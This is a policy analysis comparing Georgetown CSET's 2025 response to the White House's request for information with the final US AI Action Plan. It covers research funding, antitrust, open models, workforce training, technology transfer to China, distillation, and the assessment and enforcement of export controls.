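# Georgetown CSET's 2025 Submission on the US AI Action Plan

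## The government's request, CSET's answer and the final plan

The White House published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" (the Plan) on 23 July 2025. It is the second Trump administration's main statement of policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Before writing it, officials asked the public what it should contain, and more than 10,000 people and organisations answered. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University in Washington, sent a fifteen-page response (the submission) in March 2025. It covered topics ranging from research funding and job training to export controls and the testing of AI systems. Many of CSET's proposals resemble measures in the Plan, but some have no counterpart there, and the Plan takes the opposite position on a few.

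### The order and the request

President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which gave senior advisers 180 days to produce an action plan. The order set the goal, to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", as quoted in Mondaq's *White House Advances Development of New Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, so people who made submissions were advising on how to achieve it.

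On 6 February 2025, the National Science Foundation issued the *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which led the drafting of the Plan. A request for information (RFI) is a notice in which a US agency asks the public for written advice before it sets policy. This one appears in volume 90, page 9088 of the Federal Register, the government's official journal (90 FR 9088). The notice listed twenty possible topics, including chips, energy, open-source development, procurement and export controls, and encouraged "concrete AI policy actions". Respondents had until 15 March to file a single submission of no more than 15 pages, which had to include a statement letting the government reuse their text "without attribution".

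In April the White House (2025) announced that OSTP had put the responses online. There were 10,068 of them.

### What CSET sent

CSET is part of Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service and studies the security implications of new technologies, especially AI, advanced computing and biotechnology. It opened in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, which also funded research on the risks of advanced AI. Mia Hoffmann, Jack Karsten and Mina Narayanan led the work on the submission. Three colleagues reviewed the whole document, and twelve compiled contributions from their teams. The information on who did this work and the finer details of CSET's proposals come from CSET's *RFI响应*, a Chinese machine translation of the full text.

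Most of CSET's ideas predated the government's request. CSET (2025) describes the recommendations as drawn from its research in seven areas, including biosecurity, military uses of AI, competition between the United States and China, and the AI workforce. For example, earlier CSET work on incident reporting had proposed a definition of AI harm that included potential harm, and had suggested that regulators try out a common data format and a submission portal before making any reports compulsory. In March 2025 CSET drew on this work to call for federal reporting schemes. Its reliance on existing research probably also explains why it offered no programme for electricity supply or building permits, which take up much of the Plan.

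CSET's English summary sorts the proposals into three groups. In the first, on American leadership in AI, CSET asked for more federal research money, a more competitive market, support for open models (whose weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, anyone can download) and more training. The second, on China, covers technology transfer, export controls and intelligence gathering. The third is about getting the benefits of AI while limiting its harms, through incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, biosecurity, better testing and common rules for government purchases.

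### What kind of document the Plan is

Three officials wrote the Plan: Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP; David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who was also national security adviser. It has three pillars, in which CSET counted thirty subsections in a recap written that week. Fifteen are in "Accelerate AI Innovation", which covers deregulation, research, open models and the use of AI by industry and government. Eight are in "Build American AI Infrastructure", which is mostly about permits, electricity and chip factories, with some cybersecurity. The other seven are in "Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security", which covers exports to allies, controls on exports to rivals, national-security testing and biosecurity. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 3* (2025) puts the number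 of recommendations at more than 90.

Trump signed three executive orders on the day of the release. "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure" concerns the construction of data centres and their power supply. "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack" gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to set up a programme for selling packages of American hardware, models and software abroad. "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" deals with perceived ideological bias in the language models that agencies buy.

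Unlike those orders, which bind federal agencies within the limits of presidential power, the Plan is not binding. IAPP's *AI in every home*, an analysis published by an association of privacy professionals, calls it an advisory document without force of law, and *President Trump's AI Action Plan*, by the lawyers Rubin, Damle and colleagues (2025), likewise describes it as not formally binding. In practice, it lists what the White House would like agencies to do with the powers and budgets they already have. The subsection on manufacturing, for instance, relies on existing small-business research grants and semiconductor research funds, and on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Anything that requires a new statute or new money still needs Congress. This matters for judging CSET's success, because the White House could not have granted some of its requests, such as bigger budgets for apprenticeships,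 on its own, even if it fully agreed with them.

It also means that a recommendation in the Plan may never be carried out. CSET therefore built a tracker that lists the agency responsible for each provision and the type of action it should take. Kinoshita and Hoffmann (2025) introduced the tracker in November 2025 in *The Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence*. Mia Hoffmann also co-led the submission. Their page dates the Plan to 31 July, but the correct date is 23 July.

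### Four verdicts and a worked case

Each CSET proposal falls into one of four categories when compared with the Plan. A proposal is matched if the Plan recommends the same action, partly matched if the Plan has the same aim but uses weaker or different means, absent if the Plan does not address the point, and opposed if the Plan recommends the opposite.

In government procurement, a company that sells an AI tool to several agencies may face separate requirements at each. The full CSET text gives examples. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards laboratory, has one list of traits of trustworthy AI, and the Defense Department has another. Within the Defense Department, the military services have different policies on generative AI, and even commands within one service apply different standards for allowing software onto their networks.

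As a remedy, CSET proposed that all agencies accept "a unified set of minimum AI standards" when they buy and deploy AI, according to a roundup of responses in Just Security, an online law and policy journal. CSET expected this to save vendors effort on contracts whose requirements are nearly the same but worded differently, and to help agencies agree sooner on common tools and measures. It also hoped that if the government bought AI to one standard, this could help spread international standards that suit American firms.

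The Plan proposed an "AI procurement toolbox" that agencies would use to choose among AI models and adapt them to their own work. The General Services Administration, which does much of the government's central purchasing, would manage it. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), the toolbox is meant to create as much uniformity across the government as is practical.

The Plan seems to partly match CSET's recommendation. The aim is much the same, but the toolbox gives agencies a common way to buy AI, whereas a minimum standard sets requirements that every product must meet. Two agencies could pick the same model from the toolbox and still demand different evidence that it works, which is the duplication CSET complained about. There is a case for calling this a full match, since uniformity is the toolbox's purpose, and CSET would have more or less what it wanted if the General Services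 Administration admitted only products that met one agreed standard. But the Plan leaves that open. It does propose one condition for the whole government, that language models be "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", but this has little to do with the overlapping technical requirements CSET described.

A verdict is informative only if it is about the particular action CSET asked for. A more generous reader could restate CSET's request as "make it easier for agencies to buy AI" and award a full match, but almost everyone wanted that in 2025.

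### Agreement is not influence

Even a full match between CSET's submission and the final plan would show only that CSET and the White House agreed. It is much harder to determine whether CSET changed anybody's mind, and the documents alone will rarely be enough to do so.

The toolbox might owe something to CSET or to other respondents, but the General Services Administration might equally have had the idea already. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, used AI to extract individual recommendations from the responses. Its *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) reports 4,784 recommendations from the 721 organisations IFP judged most likely to have made substantive proposals. Of these, 476 concerned government procurement, and one recurring request was for standardised frameworks for buying AI. Google urged agencies not to create special purchasing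 rules just because a product contains AI.

Even where CSET's ideas look more distinctive, other groups often proposed something similar. CSET wanted compulsory reports of AI incidents, meaning failures or misuse that cause harm or nearly do, wherever federal agencies use AI for sensitive purposes. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, asked for a central reporting system so that the government could investigate incidents and improve its tests, and the Center for Data Innovation asked for a national database. CSET and CNAS also both wanted to reform the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes and enforces export controls, but Just Security's extracts show that they proposed different reforms. CNAS wanted a review of the controls every quarter and a significantly larger budget for enforcement. CSET wanted the bureau to work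 through scenarios before it imposed a control and to measure the effects afterwards. Such details could help trace a policy in the Plan to a particular submission. If the Plan had adopted quarterly reviews, CNAS could reasonably have claimed credit, but a general promise of tougher enforcement would have been too common an idea to trace to any one group.

The Plan also had sources outside the consultation. In its recap, CSET was fairly confident about the public's effect, writing that the Plan "reflects and incorporates many of the policy recommendations" in the responses, but it also gave a reason for caution. The Plan suggests that agencies consider a state's AI rules when they hand out federal money. CSET noted that this resembled what several large companies had requested, and that it also closely followed a moratorium on state AI rules that had recently failed in Congress, so the idea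 could have come from either.

Governments can show more clearly than this how they used public comments. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examines how three of them handled comments on AI policy. Australia's government linked the concerns people had raised to particular measures, including a temporary group of experts to help design safeguards. In the United States, officials at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration noted in a report on open models that they had sought comments, but did not show how these had influenced the result. Colombia's government credited citizens with improving its AI roadmap, but the final version, published six days after the consultation closed, kept the draft's structure and content intact. In the National Science Foundation notice for the Plan, officials promised to take comments "into consideration", and the compulsory sentence about attribution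 let them use people's ideas without naming them.

Several groups have studied the responses as a whole. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) finished *The People Have Spoken* before the Plan came out, so they could describe only what respondents wanted. They read 45 responses closely and had a language model sort the full set by type of sender and general outlook. In an earlier trial, two models agreed about 99% of the time on type of sender and about 85% on outlook. They found that industry stressed innovation, global competitiveness and federal rules that override state rules. Civil society, which in their scheme includes think tanks and universities, cared more about accountability, equity and democratic safeguards. CSET's position does not fit neatly with either group's. It wanted protection for whistleblowers and a way for people to challenge decisions made with AI, but also simpler procurement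 and wider use of American models abroad.

After the release, IAPP compared the Plan with comments from about 755 organisations. It found common ground on AI education, energy and data centres, and cooperation between government and business. It also found that the Plan did not address three frequent requests: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law, and guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. The Plan does not mention copyright even though IFP had counted 9,313 submissions from individuals, about 95% of them related to the subject. Most of those submissions were very short and offered few policy proposals.

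The most systematic comparison is *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026). It used topic modelling, a statistical technique that groups words into topics by how often they occur together, to compare the topics that individuals, academics, companies and others raised with those in the Plan. By its analysis, the Plan mainly reflects the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development, and gives less room to individuals' worries about what AI will do to their lives. This is useful evidence of whose agenda the Plan shares, but weaker evidence of whose advice the White House took, because a respondent who wants stricter export controls and one who wants them gone would both count as raising the same topic. To see how CSET fared, we have to check its requests against the Plan one by one.

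## Research funding, competition, open models and talent

### Research

Companies do most of the AI research in the United States, and they tend to choose profitable projects. CSET's *RFI响应：人工智能（AI）行动计划的发展*, the translated full text, bases its case for public funding on the research this leaves out, such as work on AI's effects on society, politics and the economy. CSET asked for steady federal money for universities, national laboratories and nonprofits to study how AI interacts with human behaviour and institutions, find better ways to measure how research turns into products, and build large datasets that anyone can use.

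Few biological datasets are large, standardised and labelled well enough to train AI systems, so CSET suggested better databases and incentives for researchers to collect data in a usable form. It also wanted academic groups to have more funding, computing power and staff. Companies build the largest biological models, but many of the specialised ones come from universities.

CSET also wanted support for alternatives to large generative models, the kind behind today's chatbots. It thought the United States was relying too heavily on one expensive approach that was close to the limits of scaling. It pointed out that China was also funding brain modelling, brain-computer interfaces for non-medical uses, and embodied systems that learn by interacting with their surroundings. Large models have kept improving quickly since March 2025, so the remark about limits looks premature. But the argument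 for funding several approaches does not depend on it, because a second approach can be worth its cost as insurance even while the first is doing well.

This is in some tension with CSET's earlier advice. CSET's *RFI Response* (2022) urged caution about the goal of general-purpose, human-like AI when OSTP was updating the National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, which guides federal spending on AI research. CSET agreed that such systems were probably decades away, but it regarded progress on making AI do what its designers intend as one of the "strong prerequisites" for any project with a realistic chance of building one. The 2025 submission asks for research on controlling AI agents, but not as a condition for pursuing general AI, which it discusses mainly in terms of competition with China.

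The two positions are compatible, because the earlier one is about whether the government should pursue general AI and the 2025 one is about which routes to fund if somebody is going to build it anyway. Still, the 2025 text gives no indication that CSET once wanted the government to go slowly. The audience was the same both times, because OSTP announced in the Federal Register (2025) that it would also use the Action Plan responses to rewrite the strategic plan.

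The Plan's text includes much of what CSET requested. The version in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) includes work on minimum quality standards for biological data used in training, automated laboratories for biology and other sciences, and credit in grant reviews for researchers who have released good datasets. It also suggests a programme to sequence the genomes of living things on federal land. These measures match CSET's request on biological data and are more specific than the request was. The Plan also briefly addresses CSET's request on alternatives. It would prioritise research into "new and transformative paradigms" and write that priority into the new strategic plan. It only partly matches the request on social research, because it would have agencies study AI's effects on jobs and wages but not on politics or social life. The Plan doesn't set a level of spending for any of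 this work.

The White House has instead asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation (NSF). In May 2025, two months before the Plan came out, it proposed reducing NSF's budget by more than half, to $3.9 billion, for fiscal 2026. Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) noted that AI and quantum research would keep their existing funding. Congress refused the overall cut and gave NSF $8.75 billion. For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the White House asked for $3.96 billion.

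NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) reserves $655 million of this for AI, about a sixth of the total. The request would cut the computer science directorate by 63% and biological sciences by 72% from 2025 levels. It would also close the directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences, an obvious funder of the research on AI and society that CSET wanted, and move some of its grants elsewhere in the agency. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing, even AI funding would be lower than in 2025. NSF also expected to fund only 7% of competitive proposals, down from 18%. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, would lose more money than NSF but a much smaller share of its budget. The Council of Graduate Schools' *FY2027 Budget and Appropriations Table*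 (2026) puts the NIH request at $41.2 billion, compared with $48.7 billion in 2026.

Congress seems likely to resist again. In *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, McKenzie (2026) reported in November that Senate appropriators wanted a modest increase for NSF, while House appropriators wanted a 20% cut. Even the House figure would leave NSF with roughly $7 billion. In early December the two chambers still had not agreed, and temporary funding was due to run out on December 11.

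But the fields CSET cared about have lost funding even though NSF's total was protected. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, found that NSF's main research account was the same size in 2024 and 2026, yet funding for social sciences fell by 40% and for biology by 27%. Part of the money went to a directorate that helps turn research into products, and its budget rose by 46%. CSET had argued for spending public money on other things because companies already have some reason to pay for that kind of work.

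AI for science has done better. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, in which the Department of Energy is linking supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data through a shared AI platform. Congress had already given the department $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI. NSF, with Capital One and Intel, announced $100 million for five AI research institutes in areas such as materials and drug discovery. In July 2026 the government pledged $5 billion for AI in federally backed science, but Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that OSTP director Michael Kratsios also expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027. If it does, scientists may get fewer grants even as their AI tools improve. That would be a particular problem for biology, where CSET was counting on university groups to build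 the specialised models.

### Competition

CSET worried that a few large technology companies could keep new AI developers out of the market. Many developers rent computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google and reach customers through phones, app stores, office software and cloud platforms. The companies that provide these products often sell their own AI or have a financial stake in a company that does.

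CSET wanted policymakers to crack down on egress fees, which cloud providers charge customers for moving data elsewhere, and on contract terms that make it hard to switch providers. It proposed rules to stop providers from giving large AI developers better access than small ones. It also proposed banning self-preferencing and bundling, so that an app store's owner, for example, could not use the store to shut out rivals to its own AI product.

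CSET also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department's antitrust division to keep examining mergers and partnerships closely, and to block mergers where necessary. In a partnership, an established company works with an outside AI developer, often as an investor, without buying it. CSET accepted that both kinds of deal can bring economies of scale, technology and talent, but they can also remove a future competitor. Partnerships get less scrutiny than mergers, even though their terms are often opaque.

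The Plan recommends a review of every FTC investigation begun under President Biden, to ensure that none of them "advance theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". Officials would also review the FTC's past orders and settlements and try to change or cancel any that unduly burden AI innovation. The review is not specifically about competition, since the FTC also polices deceptive products, and in principle it could leave every merger inquiry intact. "Opposed" still seems the right verdict on scrutiny of deals, because CSET wanted the agencies to keep scrutinizing them and the Plan has the FTC look for cases to narrow or drop. The Plan does not include CSET's proposed ban on self-preferencing and bundling.

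The Plan partly matches CSET's position on cloud computing. It acknowledges that startups and academics often cannot afford the long contracts that the largest providers require, and it proposes a financial market for computing power, like those for commodities. A startup could buy two weeks of computing at the going rate on a spot market, or use a forward market to fix a price now for a training run next spring. This would make it cheaper to start using a provider, whereas CSET was more concerned with the cost of leaving one. The two ideas would probably work best together, because a company gains little from cheap computing elsewhere if it has to pay heavily to move its data there.

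There is a reasonable case for the Plan's caution about enforcement. A small developer may be able to pay for training a large model only by partnering with a big company, and long investigations make such deals slower and riskier. Regulators who misjudge a fast-moving market could also block a deal that would have produced a stronger competitor. The case for CSET's approach is that too little enforcement does damage that is harder to see, because nobody can point to the products a startup never launched, and harder to undo, because merged companies are difficult to separate. CSET's argument is more convincing for app stores and cloud platforms, whose owners compete with the businesses that depend on them, than for partnerships, which CSET itself says could help or harm innovation.

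The government can also widen access by paying for computers itself. NSF's 2027 request includes $81 million to continue building a national computing facility led by the University of Texas, though the facility is for scientists rather than startups.

### Open models

CSET valued open models because developers can download them instead of depending on a competitor for access, outside researchers can use them to work on safety, and small organisations can build on systems they could not afford to train. It recommended that the administration leave American companies free to release them unless a model crosses a clear, measurable threshold of risk. It also recommended that the government fund studies of open models' benefits and risks, work with industry on good release practices, and promote American models abroad. CSET hoped that foreign users would then buy related American services, such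 as cloud computing, and rely less on Chinese models.

The Plan matches CSET's general position on open models. It leaves the choice of whether to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer" and calls for a supportive environment for open ones. It partly matches CSET's position on promoting them abroad. It recognises that open models could become global standards, but its export programme covers American models in general, not open ones in particular. The Plan omits the threshold and the studies of what openness itself adds. It does recommend testing powerful models for national-security risks, but this is different from studying the effect of openness.

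In 2024, under Biden, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) described how thresholds might work. It suggested that the government collect evidence on open models' capabilities, risks and benefits, and on how far they lag behind closed models. Officials would then compare chosen indicators with specified thresholds and consider intervening if a model crossed one.

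CSET wanted thresholds to account for marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already do. CDT (2024), a digital rights group, measures this against closed models and other technologies such as the internet. In an invented example, testers give the same hacking tasks to two groups of people with similar skills. One group has the internet and existing models, and the other also has the new open model. If the first group completes 20% of the tasks and the second completes 23%, the model's marginal risk on this test is three percentage points, and the developer could release it under a threshold of ten points.

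Choosing ten points rather than five is largely a judgement about how much harm is tolerable, and no test can settle it. The baseline also rises with each release. If five models in a row each add three points, all of them pass, but together they raise the share of tasks people can complete by 15 points. A Chinese release would also raise the baseline, so an equally capable American model would then add very little. A rule based only on marginal risk makes some sense, because there is little point in withholding what everybody already has, but it could approve a steady rise in total risk.

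Mistakes are also hard to correct. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that developers cannot recall an open model after release, and that users can bypass its safeguards, for instance by training it further. Testers therefore have to try the model without its safeguards before release and guess what other people will build with it. Someone must then weigh the risks they find against benefits that are at least as uncertain. In a 2024 passage quoted by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, NTIA concluded that models were "evolving too rapidly" to say whether open ones brought more marginal risks than benefits overall.

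No federal body appears to be tracking open models against such thresholds. The Plan gives NTIA the job of encouraging smaller businesses to use open models. MindStudio, a software company, reports in a blog summary of Kratsios's views that federal policy deliberately avoids fixed limits because earlier ones quickly went out of date. This account is second-hand but fits the Plan. If it is right, the administration has followed CSET's advice not to restrict open models but has not adopted the test for when to reconsider.

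### Talent

CSET's training proposals were mostly about people without advanced degrees. Apprenticeships had grown rapidly over the previous decade as federal support increased. Community colleges had long prepared workers of all ages for new industries, but their funding was uncertain, complicated and too small. CSET asked for more money for both. It wanted apprenticeship funding to emphasise technical jobs, and the government to find out whether apprentices ended up in well-paid work. It also called for full funding of the vocational programmes that many colleges rely on.

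The Plan partly matches this. Agencies would make AI skills a priority in existing funds for vocational education and apprenticeships, and the Treasury would clarify when employers can pay for AI training tax-free. CSET noted in its recap that the Plan also supports pre-apprenticeships for school pupils, as part of training workers to build AI infrastructure. But giving AI priority within a fund does not make the fund bigger, so a college that adds an AI course may have to drop another.

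CSET thought that schools were already responding to the need for AI literacy but that adults were being left out. It supported a 2024 bill by Senators Mark Kelly and Mike Rounds to help consumers make informed decisions about AI products. The Plan also covers adults, but mainly as workers, so it again matches CSET's proposal only in part. Some of the programmes that followed were for schools, such as the Presidential AI Challenge, which invites pupils and teachers to apply AI to problems in their communities and awards national champions $10,000, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory. AI-Ready America, an NSF programme with private and philanthropic backing, is closer to CSET's idea because it offers practical experience of AI to individuals, local communities and businesses.

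CSET's most distinctive proposal on talent was an AI scholarship that students would repay by working for the government. NSF already runs one for cybersecurity, called CyberCorps, which CSET considered a success because it had lasted and Congress had kept funding it. NSF had also published a report in 2024 on the need for an AI version and its feasibility. CSET suggested basing the scheme at NSF's AI research institutes. By its count, nine of the 23 already had active CyberCorps programmes to build on.

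The Plan does not include such a scholarship, and in late 2026 one looked unlikely to be created. The White House's 2027 budget request includes $21.7 million for CyberCorps itself but would cut NSF's education directorate by 64% from its 2025 level, so a new scholarship would have to compete for the remaining funds.

CSET's submission does not mention immigration, although in its July 2025 recap CSET called the Plan's silence on the subject its most notable omission. The translated text of the submission discusses attracting and keeping technical staff in government, but neither it nor the English summary mentions visas or foreign workers. In 2022, CSET had told OSTP that roughly half of the AI experts in American universities and companies were born abroad, and that limits on green cards left people from China and India waiting for decades. IFP, responding to the same 2025 request, made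 attracting top AI talent to the United States one of its main headings.

CSET's submission makes no proposal on immigration to compare with the Plan. CSET may have judged that this White House would not listen, since CSET's recap describes high-skilled immigration as a contentious issue among Trump's backers. The 15-page limit may also have contributed.

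## Technology transfer, export controls and intelligence on China

### How technology reaches China

CSET argued that China's main strength in technology has long been turning other countries' science into products. Chinese research had improved a great deal, but Chinese scientists still acknowledged that they depended on basic research done abroad. CSET thought AI was especially exposed because its digital products are easier to take secretly.

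Much of this transfer is legal. CSET (2019) described how China sends students abroad, pays foreign specialists for short visits, buys technology and sometimes whole companies, and monitors the world's scientific literature around the clock. Transfer centres with professional staff then help commercialise the technology and knowledge acquired. Intellectual property theft also occurs.

The mix of legal and illicit technology transfers is hard for the US government to handle. The FBI can investigate a theft and the Commerce Department can block an export, but neither has much reason to assess the combined effect of many lawful research visits. CSET credited American research-security programmes with some progress, though it thought China had found new methods to replace the ones they exposed. It wanted one part of government to track the whole problem, so it proposed an office or task force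 in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. According to CSET's English summary, it would monitor "both legal and illicit technology transfers to China".

The Plan has no such office. In AGORA's copy of the text, the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, would help American developers guard against hackers, insiders and other threats. Other departments would develop measures to protect technology, including in basic research and universities, and share information about those measures. The Plan's aim is similar to that of CSET's proposal, but it concentrates on guarding technology at its source. A company with excellent security can still lose engineers to legal job offers in China.

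Nobody seems to have created the office since. In April 2026, CSET researcher Andrew Lohn advised a congressional commission on how to stop China from acquiring American AI. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026) named several bodies that could coordinate the response, including CAISI and two centres at the National Security Agency (NSA), but no ODNI office. This is weak evidence that the office doesn't exist, since an intelligence agency doesn't have to announce a small task force.

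### Distillation

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the government's most detailed public accusation yet about the transfer of AI to China. It concerned distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said that distillation was the core of their development strategy.

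The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They used proxies known as "transfer stations" to get around geographic blocks, and teams of developers shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. Some campaigns collected the models' step-by-step reasoning as well as their answers. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

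China rejected these accusations the next day. A foreign ministry spokesperson attributed the country's progress to self-reliance and told Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry said that developers everywhere distil models, including American ones, and accused the United States of a double standard. It also threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times).

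The American agencies also call distillation legitimate and useful, so the two governments disagree less about the technique than their language suggests. The agencies object to the scale, the evasion and the breach of American companies' terms of use. It is unclear whether any of this is a crime. Lohn told the commission that US laws on computer fraud, copyright and economic espionage might or might not prohibit it, and that a Senate bill introduced that month could help settle the matter.

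Distillation is so close to the legal boundary that it is a good argument for having one office monitor both legal and illegal technology transfer. But it doesn't fit CSET's diagnosis perfectly, because CSET was mostly worried about China commercialising foreign science, whereas distillation copies a commercial product. The companies whose models are queried are usually the first to notice, so an ODNI office would need their help. CSET separately proposed that companies and the government exchange reports of suspicious users. It is also hard to say how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Lohn left the question open, but estimated that Chinese models had tended to be about half a year behind the leading American ones.

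### Judging a control before and after

The United States uses export controls to slow China's progress and make it more expensive. CSET proposed that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) run a scenario exercise for new controls. BIS would state its aims, test the assumptions behind them, estimate the cost to American and allied companies, and consider how China might retaliate or adapt in the short and long term. After a control took effect, BIS would regularly measure progress towards the aims, look for side effects, and track China's chip-equipment industry, chipmaking capacity and AI progress.

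The Plan recommends a new export control that would make a good test. The United States and its allies restrict exports of the main machines used in chip factories, but not of many of their sub-systems, which are specialised parts such as vacuum pumps, lasers and power supplies. The Plan asks the Commerce Department to control these as well.

Suppose BIS is considering an export control on power supplies for etching machines. It first has to decide on the goal, which might be to stop Chinese companies from building their own etching machines or to stop Chinese factories from repairing the foreign ones they already have. To judge success, it would count new Chinese-made machines for the first goal and idle foreign machines for the second.

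BIS would then test its assumptions. It might assume that Chinese suppliers need five years to make an adequate power supply, and that no Japanese or German company will step in meanwhile. It would ask engineers about the first assumption and allied governments about the second. Then it would estimate the costs. An American supplier with $300 million of sales in China that spends 15% of its revenue on research could lose $45 million a year from its research budget. Chinese buyers who expect the control might also stockpile two years' worth of parts, cutting the shortage from five years to three.

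A year into the control, BIS might find that exports of power supplies to China have fallen by 80% but that Chinese companies are producing as many etching machines as before. The control would then be well enforced but not achieving its aim, perhaps because the stockpile hasn't run out. If Chinese machines contain good Chinese power supplies by the second year, the five-year assumption was wrong, and the control may have helped to create a competitor. A fall in production wouldn't prove that the control had worked, because demand for chips might have dropped. BIS could partly check this by looking at whether production also fell for Chinese machines that don't need the restricted part.

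CSET researchers examined such a dilemma in 2024, when they considered whether controls on AI chips should also cover the general-purpose processors (CPUs) found in most computers. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Should Clarify Whether Chip Controls Apply to AI-Capable CPUs, Researchers Say* (2024), they thought exempting CPUs would probably leave China with more chips for running AI, while controlling them might lead Chinese CPU designers to earn more and develop substitutes for American CPUs sooner.

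The Plan recommends the sub-system control without asking for an assessment before or after it, so it leaves out CSET's proposal. A long public review would give Chinese companies time to stockpile, which is a reason to move quickly. But BIS could do much of the work confidentially, and a few weeks of analysis seems worthwhile for a measure that may last for years.

### Catching smugglers

An assessment of this sort can show that a control is failing, but it doesn't give BIS the inspectors to act against smuggling. CSET's submission says very little about the bureau's capacity. The Chinese translation discusses assessment at some length without proposing more staff or money, and the English summary recommends that the government "rigorously evaluate export controls" without mentioning resources. IFP's response, by contrast, has a section on export-control policy and enforcement capacity.

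This was probably a choice about what to include in fifteen pages, because people at CSET have argued for a stronger BIS elsewhere. Wolf, an export-control lawyer affiliated with CSET, has called in testimony to Congress for more resources for the bureau. Lohn said in April 2026 that BIS was underfunded. He thought that stopping even a small fraction of the billions of dollars' worth of AI chips that Chinese companies were smuggling in would justify a bigger budget.

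The Plan focuses mainly on enforcement. The Commerce Department would work with intelligence officials to find out where smugglers are diverting chips, and could then increase inspections in high-risk countries, especially those without a BIS export control officer. The Plan doesn't propose a larger budget for BIS.

The submission also suggests using features of advanced chips to verify their location. In one method, a server at a known location sends a message that only that chip can answer and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip of ten milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Slow equipment can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but a trustworthy server cannot receive a reply faster than physics allows. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the location.

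A smuggler can still keep a chip offline, and BIS would have to decide how to treat chips that stop responding to location checks. Lohn acknowledged that the checks have drawbacks, including a burden on American chip designers, and that people might get around them. But he thought some sacrifices were likely to be worthwhile because the chips are so valuable.

### Pressure on allies

CSET and the Plan both want joint export controls with allies. The Plan proposes a diplomatic strategy to persuade allies to adopt them, but it differs from CSET on what to do if persuasion fails.

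The Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) extends US export controls to some foreign-made goods produced with American technology. For example, a Korean factory that uses American machines may need a US licence to sell certain chips to a customer in China. The rule dates from 1959, but the US government has used it much more in recent years. In December 2024 the Commerce Department expanded the rule again, in a package that also put 140 companies on a trade blacklist and restricted high-bandwidth memory (Allen and Goldston 2025, *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*).

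CSET warned against overusing the FDPR. If using American parts makes a product subject to American rules, foreign companies have a reason to design products without those parts. The rule would then cover fewer goods each year, and allies would have less reason to cooperate. The Plan calls for allies to follow US controls and not to "backfill", meaning sell China what American companies no longer can. If they backfill, it recommends using the FDPR and secondary tariffs, which would penalise a country's exports to the United States because of its trade with China.

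The Plan is best described as opposed to CSET's advice on the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR). CSET wanted the government to hold back on using the rule, while the Plan would make it a standard threat and add another. The conflict is limited, since CSET objected only to overuse and the Plan presents these tools as a response to allies who don't cooperate.

The best argument for the Plan's position is that foreign companies would find American technology hard to replace. The Plan says the United States and close allies have near-monopolies on many critical parts of chipmaking, and a company can't redesign an advanced machine quickly. Without pressure, an allied supplier could take over the sales an American company gives up, and China would lose nothing. Some allies may also need new legal powers before they can copy US controls, which makes waiting for voluntary agreement slow.

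Some evidence supports CSET's view that broad American rules alienate friendly governments. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Partners, allies and industry protested, and the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *Out of Control*, a comment in the Chicago Journal of International Law, argues that the expanding FDPR is increasingly in tension with international and domestic law, and that companies are unlikely to stop it in court. USCBC, which represents about 270 American companies that do business in China and have an interest in looser rules, told BIS that many members rely on their Chinese market share to pay for more advanced work at home.

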